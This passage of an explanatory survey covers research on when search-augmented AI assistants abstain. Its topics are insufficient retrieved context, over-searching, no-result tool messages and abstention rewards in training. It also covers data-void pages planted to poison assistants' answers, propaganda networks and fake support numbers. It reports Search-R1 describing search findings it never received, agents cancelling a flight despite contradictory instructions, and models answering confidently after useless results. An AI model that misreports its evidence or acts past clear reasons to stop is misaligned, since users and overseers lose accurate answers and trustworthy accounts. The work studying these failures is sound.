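A passage can meet this definition even if the answer it gives is false. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) illustrates the definition with a question about the web's "404" error, supposedly named after a room in a famous laboratory. A passage that places Room 404 at CERN counts as sufficient, while one that only explains what the error means does not. The story of the room is a popular legend, but a program that checks sufficiency cannot detect that because it has no answer key. A fraudster's page that lists a support number is also sufficient under this definition.

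Joren and colleagues used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to label examples in bulk, after finding that it agreed with human experts on 93% of 115 difficult cases. They then compared how models answered with and without documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without documents and 52% with them. Gemini 1.5 Pro's abstention rate fell from 100% to 18.6%, while GPT-4o's barely changed, from 34.4% to 31.2%.

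Retrieval is meant to produce much of that decline, since the documents often contained the answer. But when the documents were insufficient, Gemma answered 66.1% of questions wrongly, compared with 10.2% when it had no documents, according to Rashtchian and Juan. The 66.1% figure covers only questions for which retrieval had fallen short, and these may be harder than average, but that is unlikely to explain a sixfold increase. Irrelevant text appears to make a model more likely to answer, whereas a person who sees irrelevant search results usually becomes more doubtful.

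Abstaining whenever the retrieved documents are insufficient would discard many right answers along with the wrong ones, because the leading models were correct on 35% to 62% of questions with insufficient documents. Some of those were lucky guesses at yes-or-no questions. In other cases the model had learned the answer in training, or the documents supplied one missing step and its training supplied the rest. Joren and colleagues therefore combined the sufficiency label with the model's self-rated confidence and abstained when the combined score was low. Among the questions the models still answered, this raised the share of correct answers by 2% to 10%. Training models on examples that answered "I don't know" worked less well, and those models still gave wrong answers more often than they abstained.

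Google has since built the idea into a product for businesses that searches repeatedly for sufficient context before it answers (Rashtchian and Juan, 2026, *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform’s Agentic RAG*). Repeated searching helps when the answer is in the collection. Joren and colleagues left false-premise questions out of their tests, so their results do not show what happens when there is no answer to find.

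### Evidence that there is no answer

*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. Some of the unanswerable ones are about the unknown ("Who won the 2030 World Cup in football?"), some have a false premise ("How many eggs do tigers lay?"), and some leave out a necessary detail ("What is the capital of Georgia?", which could mean the country or the American state). Nine models answered every question twice, once from memory and once with a tool that searched Wikipedia up to ten times.

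| Type of question | Answerable: right without search | Right with search | Unanswerable: abstained without search | Abstained with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | 40.7% | 60.2% | 65.0% | 60.4% |
| False premise | 50.8% | 65.3% | 69.6% | 60.7% |
| Missing detail | 73.8% | 80.6% | 27.7% | 22.0% |
| All | 55.5% | 68.8% | 54.7% | 47.7% |

Search made the models more accurate but less likely to abstain when they should. Appropriate abstention fell by the most percentage points on false-premise questions, the type closest to a request for a telephone line that does not exist.

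The averages exaggerate the harm to most of the models. One small model, Hermes 3 3B, abstained on 60.8% of the unanswerable questions without search and on 27.5% with it. Abstention fell by about 2.5 points on average across the other eight, and rose by half a point for Kimi K2, a large Chinese model. For a typical model in this test, search did little to reduce abstention, but it didn't increase it either, even though the model could now look for something and fail to find it.

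When Xie and colleagues let OpenAI's o4-mini search up to 19 times, its accuracy on answerable questions levelled off after about seven searches, but it abstained less and less often on unanswerable ones. The models in the study often searched again when they lacked evidence, and their failed attempts at unanswerable questions were among the most expensive replies.

#### Warnings-only results for machines

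The content of the retrieved documents did make a difference. Xie and colleagues had a language model sort them into positive evidence, which seems to support an answer, and negative evidence, which indicates that the question has no answer. For an unanswerable question, all positive evidence is misleading. The table shows the range across six models.

| Evidence retrieved for an unanswerable question | Abstained |
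|---|---|
| Only positive | 16–20% |
| At least as much positive as negative | 36–57% |
| More negative than positive | 72–84% |
| Only negative | 89–99% |

The last row shows that when every relevant document states that something is unknown, impossible or untrue, models nearly always repeat this in their answers, as a person would who searched for MetaMask's phone number and found only warnings. But models seldom get such results, because only 13% to 22% of the documents retrieved for unanswerable questions were negative. Writers often have no reason to state a negative, such as that tigers do not lay eggs.

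The table does not prove that negative evidence causes abstention, because authors write about the limits of knowledge mainly when a question is famous for being unsolved, and a model may recognise such a question without any documents. In a more direct test in the same paper, Xie and colleagues wrote ten artificial negative documents for each question and added them to the collection. Average abstention rose only from 50.2% to 53.8%. They suggest that the search tool ranked the new documents too low for the models to see, or that ordinary pages outnumbered them. Similarly, a company's page saying it has no phone line helps only if the search tool retrieves it.

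Changing the instructions worked better. Telling the models they could abstain, showing them examples, or having them first judge whether the question had an answer raised abstention by 11.5 points on average, and accuracy on answerable questions fell by less than two points.

The source of the documents made only a small difference to how often the models abstained. With live web search, six of the models were at their most accurate on answerable questions (72.3%) and least likely to abstain on unanswerable ones (46.5%). With a noisy collection of web text without Wikipedia's pages, they abstained on 50.1%, almost the same as with an up-to-date Wikipedia. The judging program's assessments of the replies matched people's only 84% of the time, but plainly bad results may still be easier to recognise as a failed search than nearly right ones.

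### A search tool that can report a miss

If negative documents are scarce, the search tool could return a message that it found nothing. Chandradevan and colleagues tested this in October 2026 by changing only the tool's output, without retraining the tool or the models.

The researchers needed questions whose answers were certain to be missing from the index. They used BM25 to search 21 million Wikipedia passages, and chose 257 questions that people had typed into Google and 300 from HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two articles. They tested each question with the complete index and with a filtered one. The filter removed every passage from the articles that held the answer, about 30 per question, and any other passage that contained the answer's wording. The researchers kept a question only if none of the next 50 best passages contained the answer once those articles were gone.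 They later scanned the roughly 267,000 passages that the tool had shown the models and found no leaks. A correct answer with the filtered index could therefore come only from the model's memory.

The tool could respond to a search on the incomplete index in its usual way, with its five best passages, or with one of five no-result messages:

- a bare code, "NULL_RESULT"
- an empty list
- an explanation, which added to the code that the tool had found no reliable results and that "the index may not contain the information needed"
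- a directive, which added to the explanation that the model should consider another query or answer "unknown"
- a soft warning that the results were of low confidence, followed by the usual passages

The instructions did not mention these messages. For the main tests, the researchers identified for the tool the questions whose answers had been removed, so the messages appeared for all of those questions and no others.

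The table shows how often each model abstained on questions with no answer in the index, averaged over the two sets. The second column is for the ordinary tool with an extra instruction telling the model to answer "unknown" rather than guess if the results contained no evidence.

| Model | Ordinary tool | Ordinary tool, extra instruction | Explanation | Directive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 13.8% | 18.6% | 94.0% | 96.8% |
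| Qwen3-32B | 31.4% | 42.3% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28.2% | 36.1% | 57.3% | 80.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1.6% | 14.0% | 2.8% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.2% | 20.7% | 3.7% | 6.4% |
| Search-R1 | 0% | not tested | 0.8% | 4.6% |

For the first three models, one sentence from the tool largely restored the signal. Their average abstention rate rose from 24.4% to 83.7%, and wrong answers fell from 64.5% to 10.5%. Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, the strongest models in the test, hardly changed, with their combined abstention rate rising from 1.4% to 3.2%. The instruction at the start of the conversation affected them more than anything the tool reported. Search-R1, an open model trained specifically to use a search tool, almost never abstained.

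#### What the message should say

Chandradevan and colleagues compared all five wordings most closely on Qwen3-8B and Haiku 4.5.

| Message | Qwen3-8B, Google questions | Qwen3-8B, HotpotQA | Haiku 4.5, Google questions | Haiku 4.5, HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary results) | 15.2% | 12.3% | 15.6% | 40.7% |
| Soft warning with results | 20.6% | 16.0% | 17.5% | 41.3% |
| Bare code | 83.3% | 96.0% | 25.3% | 74.0% |
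| Empty list | 85.6% | 96.7% | 25.3% | 71.7% |
| Explanation | 90.7% | 97.3% | 34.2% | 80.3% |
| Directive | 94.9% | 98.7% | 69.6% | 91.7% |

The fourth row is a true empty result, like those library catalogues used to give. It was enough to make Qwen3-8B abstain. Haiku 4.5 still answered most of the Google questions after an empty result, and abstained on most of them only when the message mentioned "unknown" as an option. Sonnet 5.5 abstained on about 3% of questions after an empty list.

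A soft warning, similar to the banners Google used to place above poor results, barely helped either model. It probably failed because the models could still copy from the passages. With the ordinary tool, 65% of their wrong answers repeated words from an irrelevant passage they were shown.

#### Detecting a miss

A real tool needs a detector because the questions its index cannot answer are not known in advance. The detector can let misses through or send false refusals, which are no-result messages for questions the index could have answered. The next table gives both rates for Qwen3-8B, with the Google questions first and HotpotQA second. The two middle rows use the same reranking model, which scores how well each passage fits the query, with a stricter and a looser threshold.

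| Detector | Unanswerable questions that got a message | Answerable questions that got a false refusal | Abstention on unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics of the BM25 scores | 16%, 37% | 5%, 7% | 26%, 26% |
| Reranking model, cautious | 26%, 39% | 4%, 6% | 29%, 32% |
| Reranking model, less cautious | 46%, 61% | 8%, 11% | 45%, 45% |
| Language model that judges each passage | 61%, 71% | 28%, 34% | 54%, 57% |
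| Perfect knowledge | 100%, 100% | 0%, 0% | 91%, 97% |

The detector that used the least compute, which was derived from the clarity score, missed most of the gaps. The language-model detector caught most of them, but it also sent a message for about a third of the questions that had answers, which lowered the accuracy of models that follow such messages. On answerable HotpotQA questions, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 32% to 24% with this detector, and Haiku 4.5's fell from 54% to 45%.

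High recall can also make a message less informative. Suppose that one HotpotQA question in ten has no answer in the index. By Bayes' theorem, the answer would then be missing in 19% of the cases where the language model gives a message, and in 42% of the cases where the cautious reranking model does. For the models that comply, detection is now the harder problem. Like the clarity score, these detectors do not check whether a page is reliable.

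### How search training teaches a model to ignore a miss

In the test, when the tool reported that it had found nothing, Search-R1 searched more often and then answered anyway. In 72% of the wrong answers it gave after such messages, its written reasoning described a finding it had never received. After four no-result messages and nothing else, it wrote "I found out that the father of Laertes is Polonius", which is true of the Laertes in *Hamlet* but did not come from any search.

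Search-R1's training explains much of this. Its developers used the usual reward, which gives nothing for abstaining, and only questions that had answers. *EchoSpec* (Yang, Zeng and Li, 2026) repeated the training on the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 and measured how often the model abstained. Before training, it abstained on 47% of questions whose evidence the researchers had deleted from the index. Within 100 training steps, the rate fell to between 3% and 14%, depending on the run, even though the prompt allowed abstention throughout.

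Yang and colleagues also report that every model they tested abstained only 5 to 10 percentage points more often when the evidence was missing than when it was present. An abstention from such a model is therefore weak evidence about what the index contains, no matter how often the model abstains overall.

Their remedy begins with a reward of 1 for a correct answer backed by retrieved evidence, 0 for abstaining on a question that has an answer, and −λ for a wrong answer. As in the scoring rule Kalai and colleagues proposed for tests, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only if the probability of being right exceeds λ/(1 + λ). When evidence is missing, abstaining earns a reward of 1.

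GRPO, the method that trained TruthRL, cancels this penalty because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If k of G replies abstain and the rest are wrong, the advantage of abstaining comes out as

√[ (G − k) / k ]

and λ has disappeared. With one abstention and three wrong answers, the advantage is about 1.7 whether an error costs a tenth of a point or ten points. In one trial with λ at 0.1, which should have encouraged guessing, the model came to abstain on 61% to 79% of questions that it could have answered. Yang and colleagues therefore subtract the average but do not divide. In the same example, abstaining then has an advantage of 0.075 when λ is 0.1 and 7.5 when it is 10, so the size of the penalty counts again.

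Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, found the same collapse with a different reward, which gave 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and a small fixed amount for abstaining. When the model had no earlier training in search, a reward of just 0.05 for abstaining made it abstain on 99.9% of questions. Searching several times and reasoning about the results is hard for a model without that training, while abstaining earns a reward immediately.

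They then made the reward depend on the question. Before training, they estimated the probability p that the model would get each question right, and set the basic reward for abstaining to

1 − p^γ

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that they call the "courage" factor. With γ at 0.2, abstaining is worth 0.02 on a question the model gets right 90% of the time, and 0.21 on one it gets right 30% of the time. A further term lowers the reward for abstaining if the model abstains more than expected, and raises it if the model abstains less.

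With this reward, a model that had first learned to search from examples gave wrong answers to about 28% of questions, compared with 44% when abstaining earned nothing. Right answers fell only from 55.2% to 52.9%, though the result comes from one 7-billion-parameter model answering questions about Wikipedia. *EchoSpec* and this study's method both require access to the model's weights, which outsiders do not have for Claude, GPT or Gemini.

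*Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) includes a test of whether such abstentions are meaningful. It trains one model to search and another to answer or abstain. When the researchers forced the second model to answer questions on which it had abstained, its accuracy dropped substantially, so it had generally abstained on questions it was more likely to get wrong.

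### Models that recognise a failed search and carry on

A model might keep searching because it does not notice that the results are useless. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* by deliberately breaking the search tool. Each HotpotQA question came with ten paragraphs to search and a limit of eight actions. When the tool failed, it returned a paragraph from a different question. After each result, the researchers asked the model, in a separate copy of the conversation, whether the result was useful or useless, so that asking could not influence what the model did next.

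The models labelled the broken tool's results useless 97% to 100% of the time. All but one also correctly identified 77% to 98% of the relevant paragraphs, so those models were not simply labelling everything useless. Yet after labelling five results in a row useless, Qwen3-8B stopped and answered on only one question out of 292, and five of the seven models did so on at most 7%. Some reasoning models similarly fail to act on a problem they have identified, pointing out a missing detail and then answering anyway.

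To test whether models that stop late are responding to the evidence or to the passage of time, the researchers compared two situations at the same step. In one, the model had judged every result so far useless. In the other, it had judged the latest result useless but an earlier one useful. A model that stops because useless results have piled up should answer more often in the first situation. The four open models they compared this way answered less often in the first situation, by 2 to 11 percentage points.

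Most advice in the prompt did not fix this:

- When the prompt stated the limit of eight actions, the smaller models waited until the last one, and when the researchers doubled the limit they waited until the sixteenth.
- When it told the models to stop after five useless results, two of the four open models followed the rule, and only in part.
- A running count of useless results did not make the three smaller models stop on it.

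The approach that worked had the surrounding software remove the search tool after five useless results in a row, leaving the model only the option to answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 then answered 114 of 284 questions correctly. When it could keep searching, it had stopped to answer at that point only once.

Those 114 correct answers came from memory, and the other 170 questions did not get a correct answer. The test counted unanswered questions as wrong, so guessing carried no penalty. The forced stop raised the score, but a searcher would have received more wrong answers than right ones, with no sign that the search had failed. The same software could as easily have made the model report the failure.

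An agent that can act as well as search can do more damage if it carries on when it should stop. In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 263 pairs of tasks in simulated systems for jobs such as booking travel and managing files. The tasks in each pair differ in one detail that makes acting right in one and wrong in the other. A model passes a pair only if it gets both tasks right, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that chooses at random would average at most 25%.

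The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of the pairs. The models averaged about 56% when a tool failed partway through the task but only 28% when two sources contradicted each other, for instance when a file and the official register gave different years for a document. A failed tool is more obvious, whereas a model with contradictory sources has to notice that it can't trust either without a further check. A searcher faces the same task when a fraudster's page and a company's own page disagree.

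Liu and colleagues also examined failures where the reason to stop emerged during the task. In 74% of them, the model went ahead after receiving that reason in a tool's output. Several models cancelled a customer's flight before detecting that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Newer models have since replaced those tested, but they will not necessarily do better, because success at the tasks did not predict whether a model would stop when it should.

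### Whether answering from memory is a fault

Chandradevan and colleagues count abstention as the desired result when the index has no answer, and Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 failed by that standard. Zhang, Wan and colleagues count a correct answer from memory as a success and continued searching as the failure, so a model that answers correctly from memory when the index has no answer would fail in the first study and succeed in the second.

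The argument for answering after an empty search is that an answer may still exist and the model may know it. In Chandradevan and colleagues' test, all 557 questions had real answers, which the researchers had removed from the index. A model could therefore truthfully say that it had found nothing, but not that no answer existed. After the explanatory message, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 answered 39% of the questions correctly from memory. Users would not have received those answers if the models had been required to abstain.

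The case against starts from the other replies. The same two models answered about 43% of the questions wrongly, and most of the rest ended with no answer. Answering scored slightly worse than abstaining on every question if a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains, and far worse if it loses three times as many. The scoring was strict about wording and probably marked some right answers wrong. Correcting for this would help the models under the equal penalty, but answering would still score worse than abstaining under the triple penalty.

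A rule that forbids answers from memory can also suppress correct ones. With the ordinary tool and the extra instruction not to guess, Opus 5.5 abstained on about a fifth of the questions. Its right answers fell by 16 percentage points and its wrong ones by only 4, so it mostly withheld answers that it had been getting right. For Haiku 4.5, by contrast, the explanatory message cut wrong answers from 50% to 26%, while right answers from memory fell only from 12% to 11%. Abstaining after a failed search therefore helps most when the model knows little, and a strong model needs some way to tell which of its memories are accurate.

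Part of the disagreement comes from the form of the tests. Both asked for a short final answer, and neither gave credit for a reply that said the search had failed and then offered an answer from memory, labeled as such. Such a reply would let the searcher know that no document supported the answer and decide whether to rely on it. Search-R1's reply about Laertes instead presented a memory as a search result, which would be misleading even when the memory is right.

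The value of an answer that a model labels as coming from memory depends on the fact, as it does for a labelled guess. An error about the father of a character in *Hamlet* does little harm, but a support number given from memory would be dangerous even if labelled. It would be useful for a model to recall that Instamart offers support only by chat, but a model that had to discard its memory after a failed search could not say so.

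## False sources, lost warnings and withheld answers, 2024 to 2026

The Instamart customer's search found a number, so a no-result message would not have helped. When a search would otherwise find nothing, a fraudster can write a page to match it.

### One planted page

*Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe and colleagues, 2026) measured how often AI assistants pass on the content of such pages. The researchers invented 56 harmless falsehoods covering the five types of data void that Golebiewski and boyd described, and published one web page about each. One page explained why all the small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow were red. Another defined "algorithmic sanctuary zones" as places without sensors or tracking. For most of the falsehoods, the researchers had first checked that ChatGPT could find little or nothing on the subject.

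Twenty-five days after publishing the pages, they asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about each falsehood in an excited, a neutral and a sceptical tone. They collected 504 replies and later took the pages down.

The planted content appeared in 156 replies, or 31%. In 144 of these the assistant cited the page, in five it used the content without a link, and in seven it only listed the page among its sources. Guerra and colleagues count all 156 as successes for the attacker, even when the reply warns the reader. Of the 149 replies that cited or used a page, 40 (26.8%) included a warning, for instance that the claim was unverified. The other 109, about a fifth of all replies, gave the content without expressing any doubt near it.

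| Tone of the question | Planted content appeared | Cited or used with a warning | Cited or used without a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excited | 33.9% | 8.3% | 24.4% |
| Neutral | 31.0% | 4.8% | 25.0% |
| Sceptical | 28.0% | 10.7% | 15.5% |

Sceptical wording had no statistically significant effect on how often the planted content appeared, but it made warnings more likely. Together, the changes in content and warnings reduced the share of replies that repeated a falsehood without a warning from 25.0% to 15.5%. Neutrally worded questions received the fewest warnings.

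Switching assistants also made no significant difference, but the experiment was too small to rule out modest effects. Adding two phrases from the planted page to a neutral question raised the share of replies containing planted content from 31% to 39%. Aslett and colleagues had found a similar effect in ordinary search with the phrase "engineered famine".

The site that hosted a page mattered much more than the user's choices. Content on the sites most visible to search engines appeared in 56% of replies, while content on the least visible sites never did. Falsehoods about recent events succeeded most often and conspiracy theories least often, perhaps because a loaded question makes an assistant more cautious.

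The 31% does not estimate how often people meet planted content in ordinary use, because every question contained the planted term or claim and the researchers chose how many pages to put on each kind of site. But they used only one page per falsehood, whereas a fraudster can repeat a telephone number on hundreds of pages.

### Why a written answer hides thin sourcing

Guerra and colleagues describe a parent who asks whether "Ulvexa", an imaginary supplement, is safe for a child. On a results page, the parent would see an odd mix of blogs and fringe forums, with no hospital, regulator or newspaper among them. An AI-written answer based on the same few pages reads as smoothly as one based on a large body of medical research, and a handful of citations makes it look complete.

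This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it, because it had no human participants and no results pages for comparison. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports a test with NewsGuard that did compare chatbot answers with results pages, and it suggests that results pages are not always safer. Researchers took 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran and wrote two questions about each, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. In July 2026 they put the questions to six chatbots with web access and to four search engines.

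One question was why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery, which Russia had in fact shelled. All the chatbots and Google's AI Overview rejected the premise. Across all the questions, the chatbots debunked the false story roughly three-quarters of the time.

To compare AI with search, NPR counted a results page as a failure only if every relevant link repeated the falsehood, and an AI reply as a failure if it did not challenge the story at all. The chatbots failed less often than the results pages, but the AI summaries above search results failed more often. A written answer can therefore still include the warning. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy researcher, told NPR that some conspiracy theories had been debunked only in Turkish, and that a chatbot had found and summarised the debunking for him. An English results page would probably not have shown it.

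The comparison is rough. A results page passes if it has one accurate link, although the reader may click on another. The search engines also included Russia's Yandex, which may have raised their failure rate. The stories were about events in the news, so the chatbots could often find reliable reports about them, whereas nobody had corrected the falsehoods that Guerra and colleagues invented.

### Whether propagandists fill the gaps or flood the web

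In March 2025 NewsGuard reported that chatbots repeated false claims from the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, in 33% of their answers to relevant questions. Meduza (2025) quotes NewsGuard's conclusion that the network was "deliberately infiltrating the retrieved data of artificial intelligence chatbots". Commentators use the term "LLM grooming" for publishing falsehoods in bulk so that language models absorb them in training or find them in searches.

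In *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues reported a much lower figure. They entered 13 prompts into ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Britain and Switzerland, running each prompt four times in each country. Of the 416 replies, 21 (5%) supported the false claim and 34 (8%) referred to a Pravda site. Only four of those 34 used the site to support a falsehood. But about a third of the other 30 presented it as one side of "conflicting reports", and only one identified it as a source of disinformation.

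The choice of prompts explains some of the gap between 33% and 5%. Three of the 13 prompts were about claims that reputable outlets had widely debunked, and none of the 96 replies to these mentioned a Pravda site. All 34 references came from the ten narrower prompts, five of them NewsGuard's own and five about details that only Pravda sites had covered. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that chatbots cite Pravda when they have little else to cite. They also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts, and for counting answers that mentioned a false claim in order to flag it.

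NewsGuard's McKenzie Sadeghi, who co-wrote the March report, also uses the term "data void". In *AI and Data Voids* (2025), Sadeghi describes Russia, China and Iran as spreading propaganda by planting falsehoods where online information is lacking. In *Talking points* (2025), Maristany de las Casas mentions research suggesting that hostile states target data voids to influence chatbots.

These accounts can both be true, because a propagandist can publish heavily on a topic that nobody else covers. Alyukov and colleagues' results count against the idea that Pravda's claims have spread through the models' general knowledge, because the claims would then have appeared in replies to the broader prompts too. The results do little to explain why the network publishes stories that nobody else covers, and Alyukov and colleagues accept that somebody may create a void on purpose. Guerra and colleagues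 have since shown that one deliberately planted page can be enough.

The disagreement matters more for the remedy. Journalists and official bodies can write reliable pages if the cause is a lack of them, but if the cause is a supply of false pages, the search tool has to recognise the source, which Copilot mostly failed to do when it cited Pravda.

### Fewer refusals and more false claims

NewsGuard also regularly tests leading chatbots on ten false claims in the news. It writes three prompts for each claim, according to Euronews (2025): a neutral question, a question that assumes the claim is true, and a "malicious" prompt meant to get around the chatbot's safeguards. The results are therefore probably worse than an ordinary reader would get.

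NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that chatbots repeated false claims 18% of the time in August 2024 and 35% a year later. Over the same period, the share of prompts they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) attributes the change to developers giving the chatbots web access and updating them to respond to more prompts. It adds that both steps made the chatbots more useful and accurate for some prompts.

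The table adds figures for July 2025 from NewsGuard's *AI False Claim Monitor* (2025). The last two rows show scores per 100 prompts using the penalties that Kalai and colleagues proposed, with one point for each debunking and none for declining.

| | August 2024 | July 2025 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 20% | 35% |
| Declined to answer | 31% | 5% | 0% |
| Debunked the claim | 51% | 75% | 65% |
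| Score if an error costs 1 point | 33 | 55 | 30 |
| Score if an error costs 3 points | −3 | 15 | −40 |

Debunkings rose from 51% to 65%, and errors rose too. Among the prompts that chatbots answered, the share of false replies grew from 26% to 35%. Whether the chatbots became worse overall depends on the penalty for an error. Their scores in the two Augusts are nearly the same with a penalty of one point but far apart with a penalty of three.

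The July figures weaken the claim that fewer refusals caused the increase. Refusals had fallen to 5% by then, yet the rate of false claims was only two points higher than a year earlier. The rate then rose 15 points in a month. NewsGuard picks new claims for each audit, and because it uses only ten, a few hard ones can change the result a lot. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) put the rate at more than 28% in January 2026.

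The lost refusals may not have been very informative. In 2024 chatbots typically declined to answer because their training data ended too early or because the subject was sensitive. They might have given either reason just as readily for a true story, so a reader could not infer from a refusal that a story was false.

In a later audit, *Risky AI*, Blachez, Chomnalez and Marchl (2026) asked three voice assistants to produce audio of false claims. ChatGPT Voice complied 45% of the time and Google's Gemini Live 50%, while Amazon's Alexa+ declined every time. The researchers attribute Alexa+'s refusals to its access to accurate news sources. As with any abstention rate, this result would be more informative alongside the rate at which Alexa+ declines to read out true stories.

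### Fraudulent support numbers

Alex Rivlin, who runs a property company in Las Vegas, needed a shuttle to a Royal Caribbean cruise ship. He couldn't find a customer service number in the cruise line's app, so he searched Google, where an AI Overview gave him a number. According to The Washington Post's *Google's AI pointed him to a customer service number* (2025), the impostor who answered knew the prices and pick-up points of Royal Caribbean's shuttles in Venice. Rivlin agreed to pay $768. The next day he found two bogus charges on his card, which he got reversed.

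Royal Caribbean, unlike Instamart, has a telephone line, so the overview hid a correct answer rather than the lack of one. The Post's reporter then found that Google and ChatGPT both gave the same number for other cruise lines, including Disney and Princess. A support number shared by competing companies is almost certainly fraudulent. An answer about a single company does not show that others share the number, though someone who searched for the number itself might notice.

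The frauds continued in 2026. *Travel scammers are tricking Google's AI bots with fake search results* (Couch-Friedman, 2026) describes travellers who lost thousands of dollars through fake call-centre numbers on Google. In September, three Israeli security researchers reported campaigns against 374 brands, including Delta, Lufthansa, Airbnb and Chase, according to Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (2026). Many of the call centres offer to carry out the caller's request but charge well above the official price, so some callers may never realise they reached the wrong company.

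The figure of 374 counts the brands that fraudsters targeted, not how often an assistant gives out a false number. OpenAI closed the researchers' report as "not reproducible" because a model's responses vary from one query to the next. This variation makes the problem harder to measure, but a false number that appears in one reply in ten still reaches a tenth of the people who ask. Google told the researchers that misleading AI answers were outside the scope of its reward programme for security flaws.

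A year earlier, Google had told the Post that it had "taken action" on several of the numbers and was working on improvements for rarer queries. OpenAI had told the Post that many of the pages ChatGPT had relied on were gone, and that its answers could take time to reflect the change. The Israeli researchers found that AI systems continue to read archived copies of deleted posts.

Two search specialists, Lily Ray and Mike Blumenthal, suggested that Google take business information only from databases it has vetted. Ray added that people would be safer if searches for business numbers produced no AI Overview. A vetted directory could bring back the empty result. If the directory were complete for the companies it covered, a missing number would mean the company had none, as in Reiter's airline database. An incomplete directory would show only that Google had no verified number, but even that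 would have warned the Instamart customer.

### Withholding the summary

In January 2026 Google removed AI Overviews for some medical searches after an investigation by *The Guardian*. The overviews had given normal ranges for liver tests without saying that these vary with age, sex and ethnicity, so a patient might have mistaken a worrying result for a healthy one. Android Authority's *Google removes AI Overviews results that gave 'alarming' medical advice* (2026) reports that Google removed them only for specific phrases. Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews as Industry Goes All-In on Healthcare* confirmed that two of the reported searches no longer produced an overview. IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most* reports that slightly different wording could still bring one back. Google said it does not comment on individual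 removals but acts when a summary lacks context.

Microsoft did much the same in the summer. After NPR sent it the queries on which Bing's summaries had failed, Bing stopped showing summaries for them. Such corrections protect people who type a question that a journalist has already tested, but most people who ask for a number that does not exist will phrase the question differently or ask about a company that no journalist has looked into.

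Withholding a summary keeps the search engine from endorsing a false answer, but it gives the searcher almost no warning, because summaries are often missing for other reasons. In *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran 11,500 queries and two additional sets through Google and recorded when a summary appeared. They collected the main results in December 2025.

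| Type of query | Share with an AI Overview |
|---|---|
| Complex questions from a Reddit forum | 94.6% |
| Political queries | 93.8% |
| Factual questions | 86.2% |
| The same factual questions, as keywords | 76.5% |
| Representative searches by real users | 51.5% |
| Shopping searches | 17.4% |
| Trending searches | 8.1% |

If one search in 100 had no legitimate answer, and Google withheld the overview from all of those searches but showed it on 51.5% of the others, a missing overview would raise the probability that no legitimate answer exists from 1% to only 2%. Even for factual questions, where overviews are usual, the probability would rise to only 7%. The searcher would also need to know how often overviews normally appear for that type of query, and the two rows for factual questions show that the rate depends on wording as well as subject.

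The low rate for trending searches might mean that Google is cautious about breaking news, when reliable information is scarce. But its overviews appeared for 27 of NPR's 30 questions about false stories in the news. Wording may explain some of the difference, because trending searches are often a name or a short phrase, and Grossman and colleagues found that short queries and those not worded as questions get fewer overviews.

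### Showing the sources

If a summary does appear, a careful searcher might scroll down to check it against the ordinary results. Grossman and colleagues' comparison shows that this list is mostly a different set of pages. They measured the overlap between two lists of sources, A and B, with the Jaccard similarity, the number of pages on both lists divided by the number on either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

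On a scale from 0 (no sources in common) to 1 (identical lists), the average similarity was 0.18 between AI Overviews and ordinary Google results, 0.16 between Gemini and ordinary results, and 0.11 between AI Overviews and Gemini. Each list had about nine sources, so an overview and the results below it typically shared about three.

Ordinary search was more likely to return popular websites and those of governments and educational institutions. The AI systems favoured pages owned by Google, and their sources changed more when the same query was repeated or slightly reworded. For a question like the Instamart customer's, the evidence has to be traceable to the company. A company's statement that it has no telephone line might appear in the ordinary results while the overview relies on other pages. The study did not test such questions, but the low overlap between the two sets of sources makes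 this mismatch possible. The low overlap also means that the ordinary results give searchers a second set of evidence, if they look at it.

Citations do not guarantee that the answer matches its sources either. According to NPR, researchers at Washington University in St. Louis found that the cited pages did not support about one in nine factual claims in AI Overviews. Most of these claims had no citation, and a small fraction were fabricated.

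Some of Google's recent changes make checking harder. In August 2026 it began expanding overviews automatically for some queries, which pushes the ordinary results further down the page, as Barry Schwartz (2026) reports in *Google is dynamically expanding AI Overviews for some queries*. By October it was testing overviews without the card that links to their sources, according to Schwartz (2026) in *Google Testing Dropping Citations Cards From AI Overviews*, though it may not keep that design.

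### Labelling thin evidence

A more direct remedy is for chatbots to state where a claim comes from and how reliable the evidence is, as some replies already do. When NPR's researchers asked how many people had signed a petition for the resignation of Taiwan's president, ChatGPT replied that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts rather than audited data.

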